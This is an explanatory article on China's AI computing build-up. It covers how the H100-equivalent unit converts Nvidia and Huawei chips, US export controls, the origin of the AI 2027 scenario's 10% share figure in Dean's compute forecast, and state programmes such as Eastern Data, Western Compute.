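# China's state-backed AI computing build-up and its share of world AI compute

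## What AI compute is and how a country's share is counted

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. China is building large sites for these chips through central planning, local government money, state-owned firms and private technology companies. A widely repeated estimate of its share of the world total is about 10%, but published estimates range from about 5% to above 20%. Much of that range comes from differences in which chips people count, whose chips they count, where those chips are located, and what unit they use.

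### Chips and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. They suit AI because its two main jobs, training and inference, break down into simple arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel. Training adjusts a model's stored values, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model for users.

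Neither job can be done on one chip. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity. A single Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would need about 8,000 years to do that at its full rated speed. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, which would cut the time to a month at that speed. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed. At 40% of it, the rate Dean (2025) assumes in *Compute Forecast*, training would take about ten weeks.

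Memory limits inference. A model with a trillion stored values takes up about a terabyte at eight bits per value. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least thirteen of them, and serving it to many users takes more.

Engineers link chips into clusters, groups connected closely enough to work on one job. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips each and draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the power of an ordinary data-centre rack, and a network joins the racks to one another. During training, the chips must repeatedly exchange corrections to the model, and each has to wait for the slowest link. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, but Epoch AI notes that this adds points of failure. A country's total compute therefore doesn't show the size of its largest cluster, which matters because a hundred thousand chips in one place can take on work that the same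 chips, scattered among fifty owners, cannot.

### Speed, precision and the H100-equivalent

Chip makers state speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP/s and one EFLOPS is 10^18. A speed figure means little without the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number in the calculation. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but it also means less data to move and simpler arithmetic, so halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. An H100 runs at about 1 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and about 2 PFLOPS with 8-bit ones. Press releases often omit the precision, so a site advertised at "1 EFLOPS" could hold the equivalent of 1,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, or 500 if it is for 8-bit ones.

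To compare chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, uses this definition:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

The speeds are "dense" ratings, which exclude the higher figures chipmakers quote for calculations that let the chip skip zeros. Epoch chose eight-bit speeds because AI companies now widely use eight-bit formats for inference, and leading laboratories also use them for training. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

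Dean reaches the same result using total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 scores about 15,800, and dividing by eight gives its 8-bit speed of roughly 1,975 trillion operations per second. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores 2,368, which gives 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 times the H100's speed.

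Huawei's chips are harder to convert. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes behind the same database, lists 8-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B ranging from 560 to 800 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the newer 910C. Epoch assumes the chip runs twice as fast at eight bits as at sixteen, which gives 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The last column below gives the conversion factors implied by the unit counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The estimate draws on Epoch's data.

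| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Divided by the H100's speed | Factor in use (H100e per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 1,975 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.28–0.41 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500–1,600 (assumed) | 0.76–0.81 | 0.77 |

A hundred thousand H20s count as 15,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), while a hundred thousand 910Cs count as 77,000, so raw chip counts are a poor measure of a country's AI compute. The 910C's factor of 0.77 may be too high, because it assumes the chip does 8-bit work faster than 16-bit work. If it doesn't, the factor would drop to about 0.4, lowering every estimate of Chinese compute that relies on Huawei's output.

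### What the unit leaves out

The H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. Inference is often limited by memory speed instead, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's stored values from memory. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed next to the processor, and its speed varies widely between generations. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* lists memory bandwidths of 3.2 terabytes per second for the Ascend 910C, 4.8 for Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100's family), 8 for the Blackwell generation that followed and over 22 for Vera Rubin, the newest.

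H100e can be a poor measure of how well a chip runs inference. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model, though it counts as less than a sixth of one. Jason Li of Epoch built an index that scores chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). On the tasks Li modelled, in which AI agents work through many steps, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's inference capacity grew 4.6-fold by this measure, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e counts therefore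 understate what China's H20s can do in inference, but they also understate how far the newest American-designed chips have pulled ahead.

Numerical precision adds to that second error. Blackwell chips can process 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit numbers. Hopper chips get no comparable speedup, so comparing the chips by their 8-bit speed leaves out this difference.

Links between chips matter most for training. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips in a group of eight Nvidia B200s can read a combined 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes per second with one another. How a maker connects the chips can matter as much as the chips themselves. In Li's index, a GPU in a 72-GPU GB300 system has about 1.9 times the capacity of a GPU of the same Blackwell Ultra design in a group of eight.

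There is disagreement about how much this handicaps China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2026 that AI is a parallel problem and that a country with cheap energy can simply combine four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk responded with an example of two invented countries that each own 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, including a core of 300,000 modern ones in a few tightly wired sites. The other has about 7 million, nearly all older or weaker. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first can train the next generation of leading models, because each extra weak chip adds communication until adding more chips no longer increases speed. Communication does limit training, but an invented example cannot show where the limit lies, because that depends on how well engineers can network weak chips. Countries with equal H100e totals may therefore differ greatly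 in their ability to train models, and the totals cannot be used to measure that difference.

Software and reliability are even harder to quantify. A chip reaches its rated speed only if programs use it well, and ChinaTalk leaves open whether Chinese chips perform as specified. Smuggled Nvidia chips come without Nvidia's repair service. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch subtracts chips that have burnt out, so these generally stay in the count.

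### Owned, located and used compute

Even with a perfect unit, measuring a country's share requires a rule for which chips belong to which country. The three common rules assign a chip by who owns it, where it is located, or who runs work on it. These rules give different shares because of remote access, the use of chips in another country through a cloud service.

Suppose the world has 1,000 identical chips, and a country's companies use 150 of them. Those companies own 70 of the chips and keep them in the country. Another 30 are also in the country, but the companies rent them from a foreign cloud provider. The last 50 are foreign-owned chips abroad, which the companies rent over the internet. The country's share of world compute can correctly be given as 7%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether one counts the chips it owns, hosts or uses.

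The differences are large in practice. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it owned very little of this and rented from Microsoft, Oracle and others. For China, Dean estimated that the four largest technology companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9% of world AI compute at the end of 2024, while Chinese users as a whole had 14%. The gap comes from an assumption that China used about half of the compute in the "rest of the world" category, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarises a measure of where compute is located, based on customs records and domestic production. By this measure, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

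A comparison can count the same chips twice if it applies a different rule to each country. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with the total compute available to Chinese firms. That is a sensible way to judge what Chinese developers can work with. But an American data centre that rents chips to a Chinese customer can appear on both sides, so the ratio does not convert into a share of a world total.

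### The stock and the year's additions

A country's share can also refer to all the chips in existence or only to those added in a given year. The two shares diverge quickly because the total is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The chip designers in its database sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, about half of the roughly 20 million sold in all the years covered.

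A country that held 15% of a world stock of 10 million H100e and received 5% of the 10 million added over the next year would then hold 2 million out of 20 million, or 10%. A report on that year's sales would give its share as 5%, while a report on the stock a year earlier would give 15%. When other governments restrict a country's supply, its share of the stock will fall more slowly than its share of new chips, and an estimate even a year old may be out of date.

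Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, but some then wait months for a building or a power connection.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2025

American export controls limited which chips China could buy, and the way they were designed made China's mix of chips hard to convert to H100e. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, and similar chips. The rule was based on a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e, even though it is worse than an H100 for a large cluster.

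BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with much stricter limits on arithmetic speed, which covered both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which went on sale in February 2024. Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to 15% of an H100's but left its memory bandwidth largely intact. In late 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. This directly affected Huawei, which had relied on imported memory for its Ascend chips.

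In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20 as well. Official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new AI compute there, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The United States has since turned to licensing exports of the more powerful H200. The restrictions up to that point did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, a route that BIS closed only in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group.

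## Where the 10% figure comes from

The claim that China holds about 10% of the world's AI compute comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Its five authors, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy but present the result as one of many possible futures. They consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest.

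### The Centralized Development Zone

In the story, two fictional companies lead the AI race, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By 2026 China has kept about 12% of the world's AI compute by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own chips, which are about three years behind the best. Its leader then nationalises AI research and sets up a Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at Tianwan, a real nuclear power station on China's east coast, where DeepCent gets a giant data centre. Over 80% of the country's new AI chips go to the CDZ.

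The zone is the forecasters' invention, and no official Chinese programme corresponds to it.

The 10% figure appears three times, each time for a different entity. In its summary of the story, under the year 2026, the AI Futures Project writes that the zone's millions of chips correspond to "10% of the world's AI-relevant compute", about as much as a single top American lab has. In the full text of *AI 2027*, the chapter for August 2027 gives 10% as DeepCent's share and, a few paragraphs later, as the share for China as a whole, against 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together. The claim that "China has 10% of world compute" therefore matches a line in the scenario, but that line describes an imagined August 2027.

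### Dean's compute forecast

The shares are based on the *Compute Forecast* by Dean, one of the five authors. Dean counts a chip only if its total processing performance (speed multiplied by bits per number) is at least 4,000 and that rating divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 4. These thresholds are just below Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of 2021. As a rule of thumb, Dean counts any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

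The H20, with a rating of 2,368, fails the first test. But the scenario's tally of Chinese compute includes H20s, so applying Dean's threshold strictly would lower China's total.

Dean estimates that the world had 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, 8.5 million a year later and about 10 million in March 2025, and forecasts 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast assumes growth of about 2.25 times a year, because chips of a given area improve about 1.35-fold a year and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Dean bases the second number on the two tightest steps in production, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Dean expects capacity in both to double every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

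Dividing the stock among countries is shakier. For the five largest American buyers, Dean sets out what each spent on AI servers in 2024 and how much compute it gained. There is no such table for China's big four technology companies, whose 9% share at the end of 2024 comes to roughly 770,000 H100e. Owners outside the United States and China held another 9%, and adding half of that gives the share used by China:

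9% + (½ × 9%) = 13.5%, which Dean rounds to 14%

Crediting China with half of the rest of the world's compute is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. A quarter would give about 11%, and all of it would give 18%.

Dean expects the big four's share to fall to 8% and the rest of the world's to 5% by the end of 2027. The same calculation then gives 10.5%, but Dean puts China's share at about 12% in one place and 13% in another. Smuggling may explain the difference, since Dean expects it to raise the national total well above what the big four own, but he gives no figure for smuggling.

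Dean calls this part of the work uncertain but informed, and says that public information is scarce. Even so, Europe 2031, a later set of projections for world regions, draws heavily on Dean's figures for the growth of global compute.

### The country, the project and the zone

Three quantities are easy to confuse. China's national share is the compute available to all Chinese users, with estimates ranging from 12% to 15% before the drop to 10% in August 2027. The pooled share, about 10%, is what a single national project could use. The zone's share is the part of that pool located at Tianwan.

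The notes to the scenario give amounts in H100e, so the three can be compared with Dean's world totals. In AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, China has 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 and 3 million a year later. By February 2027 its stock has doubled since early 2026, and 80% of the added compute has gone to the zone. The zone therefore has 40% of the national total, or 2 million H100e, with 2 gigawatts of power. By August 2027 it has 60% of the national total, or 5 million H100e, and DeepCent uses another 15% at other sites.

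Dean's totals are for the end of each year. Assuming steady growth in between, the shares work out as follows.

| Date in the scenario | World stock (H100e) | All of China | DeepCent's pool | The zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | about 12 million | 1.5 million (12%) | none yet | none yet |
| Mid-2026 | about 27 million | 3 million (11%) | almost 1.5 million (5–6%) | just founded |
| February 2027 | about 45 million | 5 million (11%) | not stated | 2 million (4%) |
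| August 2027 | about 70 million | 8.3 million (12%) | 6.3 million (9%) | 5 million (7%) |

The national share stays at 11% or 12%, so the story matches the forecast on this point. The summary's claim about the zone, which it dates to 2026, is less accurate. In that year Tianwan has the power supply for the world's largest centralised cluster but is at least a year from having the chips to fill it. If every chip China added after August 2027 went to the zone, and China ended that year with Dean's 12% to 13% of the world total, the zone would reach 9% or 10% in December. The summary's 10% is much closer to the share held by DeepCent's whole pool.

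The August 2027 chapter has a smaller mismatch. The main text puts China's share of world compute at 10%, with "almost all" of it working for DeepCent, while the note to the same passage implies a 12% share, with three-quarters of it working for DeepCent.

The 3 million figure for mid-2026 also depends on some odd conversions. The AI Futures Project attributes the year's increase of 1.5 million H100e to 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s (450,000 H100e), 2 million Huawei Ascend 910Cs (800,000) and about a million legal imports such as the H20 (250,000). It therefore counts each GB300 as 7.5 H100s, although the chip's rated 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times an H100's. Even if "GB300" here means a board with two processors, the factor should be 5. It counts each 910C as 0.4 of an H100, about half the factor in ChinaTalk's count. With the usual factors for both chips, the increase would be about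 2 million H100e, and China's share in mid-2026 would be closer to 13%.

### The argument for pooling

Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. The AI Futures Project replied in a follow-up post, *Why America Wins*, which estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. A survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers found a similar split. The group expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, which would leave the United States with five times China's compute.

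No single American company controls that 75%. Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%. What a developer can train depends on the compute in its own project, so a government that pooled its country's chips could close much of the gap without acquiring more. In the group's scenario, China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project by 2027, while the leading American company grows to 15% or 20%. The United States would still have five times as much compute as China, but its leading project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. This is why the scenario puts China only three to six months behind.

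The group describes these assumptions as generous to China. They require the United States to keep enforcing its export controls badly, and China to pool nearly all its compute within about a year while American companies barely pool theirs. Pooling helps China only while the United States does not do the same. In the story, the White House draws up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share from 20% to 50% and restore the fivefold gap.

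The argument also depends on China having a large share of world compute. With 15%, China could leave a third of its compute running shopping and video apps and still give one project 10% of the world total. With 10%, it would have to pool everything. With 5%, the lowest of the common estimates, a fully pooled Chinese project would have a third or a quarter of the American leader's compute.

China's pooled chips are weaker on average and come from several makers. DeepCent therefore needs more of them, which strains the network, and its engineers have to write more complicated training code that runs slower and fails more often. The AI Futures Project counts this as a handicap on top of the shortfall in processing power. The scenario's boldest assumption is that this handicap mostly disappears within about a month, because DeepCent uses a stolen American AI model to work on the problem. Without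 that help, the pooled 10% would accomplish less than 10% held by an American company.

The group assumes that when nationalisation begins, only about half of China's compute goes to the collective effort at first, because the rest runs recommendation systems and other services or sits in many small, scattered clusters. The companies start by sharing ideas. Later, they also share models and split work between their data centres, with one site training a new model, for instance, while another produces data for it.

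AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. According to public reports, these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, those figures imply that American companies were adding more than six times as much compute as Chinese ones. A fivefold gap would slowly widen at that rate, though the group concludes that the gap will stay about the same.

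### The dispute over Chinese chip production

In an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a reader objected that the forecast had neglected China's own chip industry, arguing that Dean's section on production "basically completely ignores China". The CloudMatrix 384 is a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough for them to share memory and work almost as one machine. Huawei announced it on 10 April 2025, a week after *AI 2027* came out.

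Another participant agreed that the system mattered, because large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, run fast only on big groups of tightly linked chips. Hardly anyone outside Nvidia and Google had built such groups. But Huawei had imported all the memory for its 910C chips and had used intermediaries to order the processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC's policy is not to sell to Huawei. Huawei had enough parts for about 1.1 million chips, which together would match the 16-bit speed of some 350,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, roughly the number that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to hold in summer 2026. In this participant's view, China had shown that it could design and assemble such a machine, but not yet that it could make the parts in quantity.

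The objector found this explanation mostly convincing but thought it belonged in the forecast, because Huawei's chips had been training language models since 2022 and leaving them out made the work look unserious. One of the forecasters answered that the forecast did predict China's total compute, including domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. The forecaster said CloudMatrix didn't change the result because it was still about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much. The forecaster gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

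The objector was right that the production section does not model Chinese manufacturing. Dean projects world output from TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and assumes that the rest of the market will follow a similar trend. He mentions Chinese manufacturing only briefly, among the forecasts for owners. However, the totals do include Huawei's 2 million chips, which supply more than half of the compute that China gains in the year to mid-2026.

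The scenario's figure of 800,000 H100e looks high, if anything. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Even if all of them were 910Cs and each counted as 0.77 of an H100, they would come to about 310,000 H100e. The periods differ by six months, and output may have risen in the first half of 2026, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that the scenario underestimated Chinese production.

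The longer-run dispute is about how soon China can make advanced chips without foreign help. SMIC, its leading contract chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, and those chips perform worse. To catch up fully, it would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese output in the early 2030s if export controls stay leaky, and possibly not until the late 2030s if the United States tightens them. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI develops more slowly than the scenario assumes. In June 2026, the group published a more detailed forecast of Chinese progress in lithography, with Dean as one of its three authors.

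### How the forecast has held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that AI progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but that compute growth was mostly on schedule, with a possible exception for the size of the largest training run. They graded only the predictions for 2025, so they did not assess the zone, which belongs to 2026 and 2027. The group's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, doesn't update the forecast for the zone either. In it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think the American and Chinese governments should do to delay superintelligence, and call this a recommendation rather than a prediction.

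Outside estimates give some support to the forecast's totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, whereas Dean had expected it to roughly double. For China, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled in through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, almost exactly what the scenario's path from 1.5 million to 3 million would give for the end of 2025. This is 11% of Dean's world total of 18 million. The match is uncertain, however, because Epoch's range for smuggling alone is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

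There is much less evidence that China would pool its chips under one developer. In March 2026 the Chinese cabinet's annual work report called for ultra-large computing clusters, coordination between computing and power supply, and better national monitoring of computing resources, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s AI boom is rewiring its power grid*. Four government bodies issued a joint plan for AI and energy in May. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) describes the policy as a mandate to develop such clusters alongside the power infrastructure that supplies them. A giant data centre beside a nuclear plant would fit that policy well. But the policy provides for many clusters, and monitoring chips is very different from taking them from their owners and giving them to one developer.

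China is also trying to connect distant sites. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* describes a network that supposedly lets data centres spread over that distance work as one pool, at 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that held for large training runs, China could pool compute without moving any chips, and would hardly need a zone. But a vendor's blog post is weak evidence for such a strong claim, and a shared network doesn't determine who gets to use the chips on it.

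The scenario depends most on Chinese leaders being determined to win a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use rather than win that race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. A government with those aims would have little reason to strip Alibaba and ByteDance of their chips for a single project.

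## State plans, state money and computing zones

China's government steers where companies build data centres and pays for some of them. It spreads them across the country instead of gathering them at one site like the scenario's Centralized Development Zone. Its main programme, "Eastern Data, Western Compute" (EDWC), names regions where data centres should concentrate. Private companies, state-owned firms and local governments all build in these regions, and each keeps its own chips.

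### Eight hubs and ten data-centre clusters

EDWC sends computing work from China's crowded east to data centres inland. It applies the same idea as three national projects, begun in the early 2000s, to carry water, electricity and gas to regions short of them. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces EDWC to a March 2020 plan from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's economic planning agency. The western province of Gansu began a pilot that September, and on 17 February 2022 the government ordered construction to start nationwide.

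The programme has eight computing hubs, each covering a province or a group of neighbouring cities and provinces, and ten data-centre clusters within them. A cluster here is an area full of data centres with many owners, and its chips need not be linked. Hanso compiled the hubs' reported capacity and targets from Chinese industry data.

| Hub | Data-centre clusters | Reported capacity in 2024 (EFLOPS) | Target (EFLOPS) |
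|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | 22.8 in Zhangjiakou (32-bit) | 50 in Zhangjiakou by 2025 |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | not stated | over 45 in Wuhu by 2027 |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | 50.6 in Shaoguan | 38 outside Shaoguan by 2025 |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | 15 in Sichuan, 3 in Chongqing | 40 in Sichuan by 2027, 35 in Chongqing by 2026 |
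| Guizhou | Gui'an | 55 | 150 by 2025 |
| Gansu | Qingyang | 50 | 100 by 2025 |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | 31 (16-bit) | 800 in Zhongwei by 2027 (16-bit) |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | 50.6 | 79 in Horinger by 2025 |

These figures can't be added into a meaningful total because most are given without a numerical precision. Some of the targets are also hard to believe. Ningxia's target of 800 EFLOPS would be about 26 times its 2024 capacity, and Hanso thinks it looks unfeasible, although the region's own documents support the figure.

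Other places have kept up with their plans. Qingyang passed 100 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, and Gansu's government expects it to exceed 150 in 2026, according to China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (2026). Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute by May 2026, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). That is more than five times the 2024 figure, but neither figure has a stated numerical precision, so part of the rise could come from a change of unit.

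### The case for moving west

In 2022 eastern China had 80% of the country's compute, while the west had 70% of its renewable energy. The NDRC argued that cheap western power should save a great deal, because electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. In Inner Mongolia, renewable power costs data centres about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year, according to *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

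In the ChinaTalk article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, Irene and Nick reply that operating costs leave out the chips and the building, which cost far more than the power. Their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the total cost of a 400-megawatt site over three years. Halving the power price would then cut the total by 2% or 3%, a saving that poor connections or a lack of skilled staff could easily cancel out. In 2021, North, East and South China had 87.5% of the country's data-centre specialists.

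Electricity is a larger share of total cost when chips are cheaper or less efficient, so the case for building in the west is somewhat stronger for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's. Western provinces also have room for new power plants, which matters when a site needs hundreds of megawatts. Neither advantage helps in serving users in Shanghai who want an immediate answer.

From the start, the policy assigned work that can wait to the western hubs and urgent work to hubs near the big cities, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP. A 2023 policy document then called for 60% of the country's new compute to go into the hubs. Three of the eight hubs surround the richest eastern cities, and a fourth surrounds Chengdu and Chongqing, so a company can build inside a hub without going anywhere remote.

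Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu have the most computing capacity of any provinces, according to 2025 data from a government research institute. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are the only remote western hubs in the top ten. Irene and Nick conclude that most of the growth has gone to the outskirts of eastern cities. The ranking supports them on where capacity is greatest, but without the underlying amounts it doesn't show how far the east leads.

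### Money spent and money promised

Direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024 and had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan altogether, according to the head of the National Data Administration, which has coordinated much of the programme since 2023. The direct investment is small for a national programme more than two years old. Three private companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, were on course to spend about three times that amount on capital investment in 2024 alone.

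Plans have since grown much faster than operating sites. Inner Mongolia plans to invest 731.1 billion yuan (about $108 billion) in computing infrastructure, but Trivium China notes that projects already running in May 2026 accounted for only 7.46% of that, or about 55 billion yuan. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up in the region, with a combined investment of over 200 billion yuan. If both figures are right, most of that private money is still going into unfinished projects or has only been pledged.

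### How the state supports data centres

Central planners have more influence over where data centres are built than over who owns them. The NDRC chose the hubs, and provincial leaders head the groups that oversee construction in several of them. The NDRC's strongest tool is the energy quota, the permission that a large data centre needs to draw power. In late 2024 the NDRC stopped granting quotas for new data centres, with possible exceptions for sites that are in one of the eight hubs and use Huawei chips, according to a Chinese report translated by ChinaTalk. The ban could push private companies towards the hubs and Huawei without costing the state anything. Ministries also pay for research. A notice translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, invites companies to apply for subsidies to develop 22 computing technologies by 2026.

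Local governments build their own computing centres, often through companies they control. The business magazine *Caijing* counted at least 30 tenders for such centres between January and mid-October 2024, worth 27.5 billion yuan, and its list was far from complete. Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres announced before March 2025, of which 106 were operating. Every province-level region except Tibet had at least one. In Shuanghe, a small city near the border with Kazakhstan, a state organisation that runs towns and farms across Xinjiang is overseeing a 2.3 billion yuan centre with a planned capacity of 5 EFLOPS.

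State telecom companies spend much more. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan on computing in 2024, 13% more than the year before, as they shifted money away from 5G networks. China Mobile sought bids for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, or between 37,000 and 74,000 chips at the usual four to eight per server. According to some reports, 85% of the computing equipment it installed that year was Chinese-made.

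The central government helps finance national data infrastructure through its budget and very long-term treasury bonds, and cities have smaller funds. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has set up a 2 billion yuan fund and has paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mainly for power and computing infrastructure (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

Jiujiang also rewards companies for the electricity they use. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year saves about 88 million yuan for each 0.1 yuan cut from the price of a kilowatt-hour. A 2024 central government action plan proposed abolishing cheap local power rates for heavy users, partly to drive out wasteful sites. Jiujiang's rewards, reported in June 2026, suggest that local governments have kept helping with power bills, though not always by lowering the price.

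Cities use computing vouchers to subsidize AI companies that rent chips, rather than the companies that build computing centers. A voucher covers part of the rental bill, and the AI company chooses among approved providers. Shanghai pays 20% of contracting costs for work on core algorithms and new models, and another scheme refunds 10% of the rent for training large models on chips in the city. Hangzhou announced a budget of 50 million yuan (about $7 million) a year for small and medium-sized firms. These sums can help a start-up but are far too small to pay for a large cluster.

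### Who pays, who owns the chips and who uses them

*Caijing* divided China's builders of AI computing centres into three groups, and ChinaTalk's translation gives the 2024 spending of each.

| Builder | Reported spending in 2024 | Owner of the chips | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | over 130 billion yuan (projected) | the companies | their own services and cloud customers |
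| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5 billion yuan (planned) | the telecom companies, which the state controls | government bodies and business customers |
| Local governments and state-owned firms | at least 27.5 billion yuan (to mid-October) | local state bodies and their companies | local firms, or cloud companies that rent the capacity |

The two state groups account for about 46% of the total. Their true share could be higher or lower, because the table omits two private companies, ByteDance and Huawei, and one state company, China Unicom, and its first row counts all capital spending, including land. Still, the table shows that the state is a very large buyer of AI chips, though probably not the main one.

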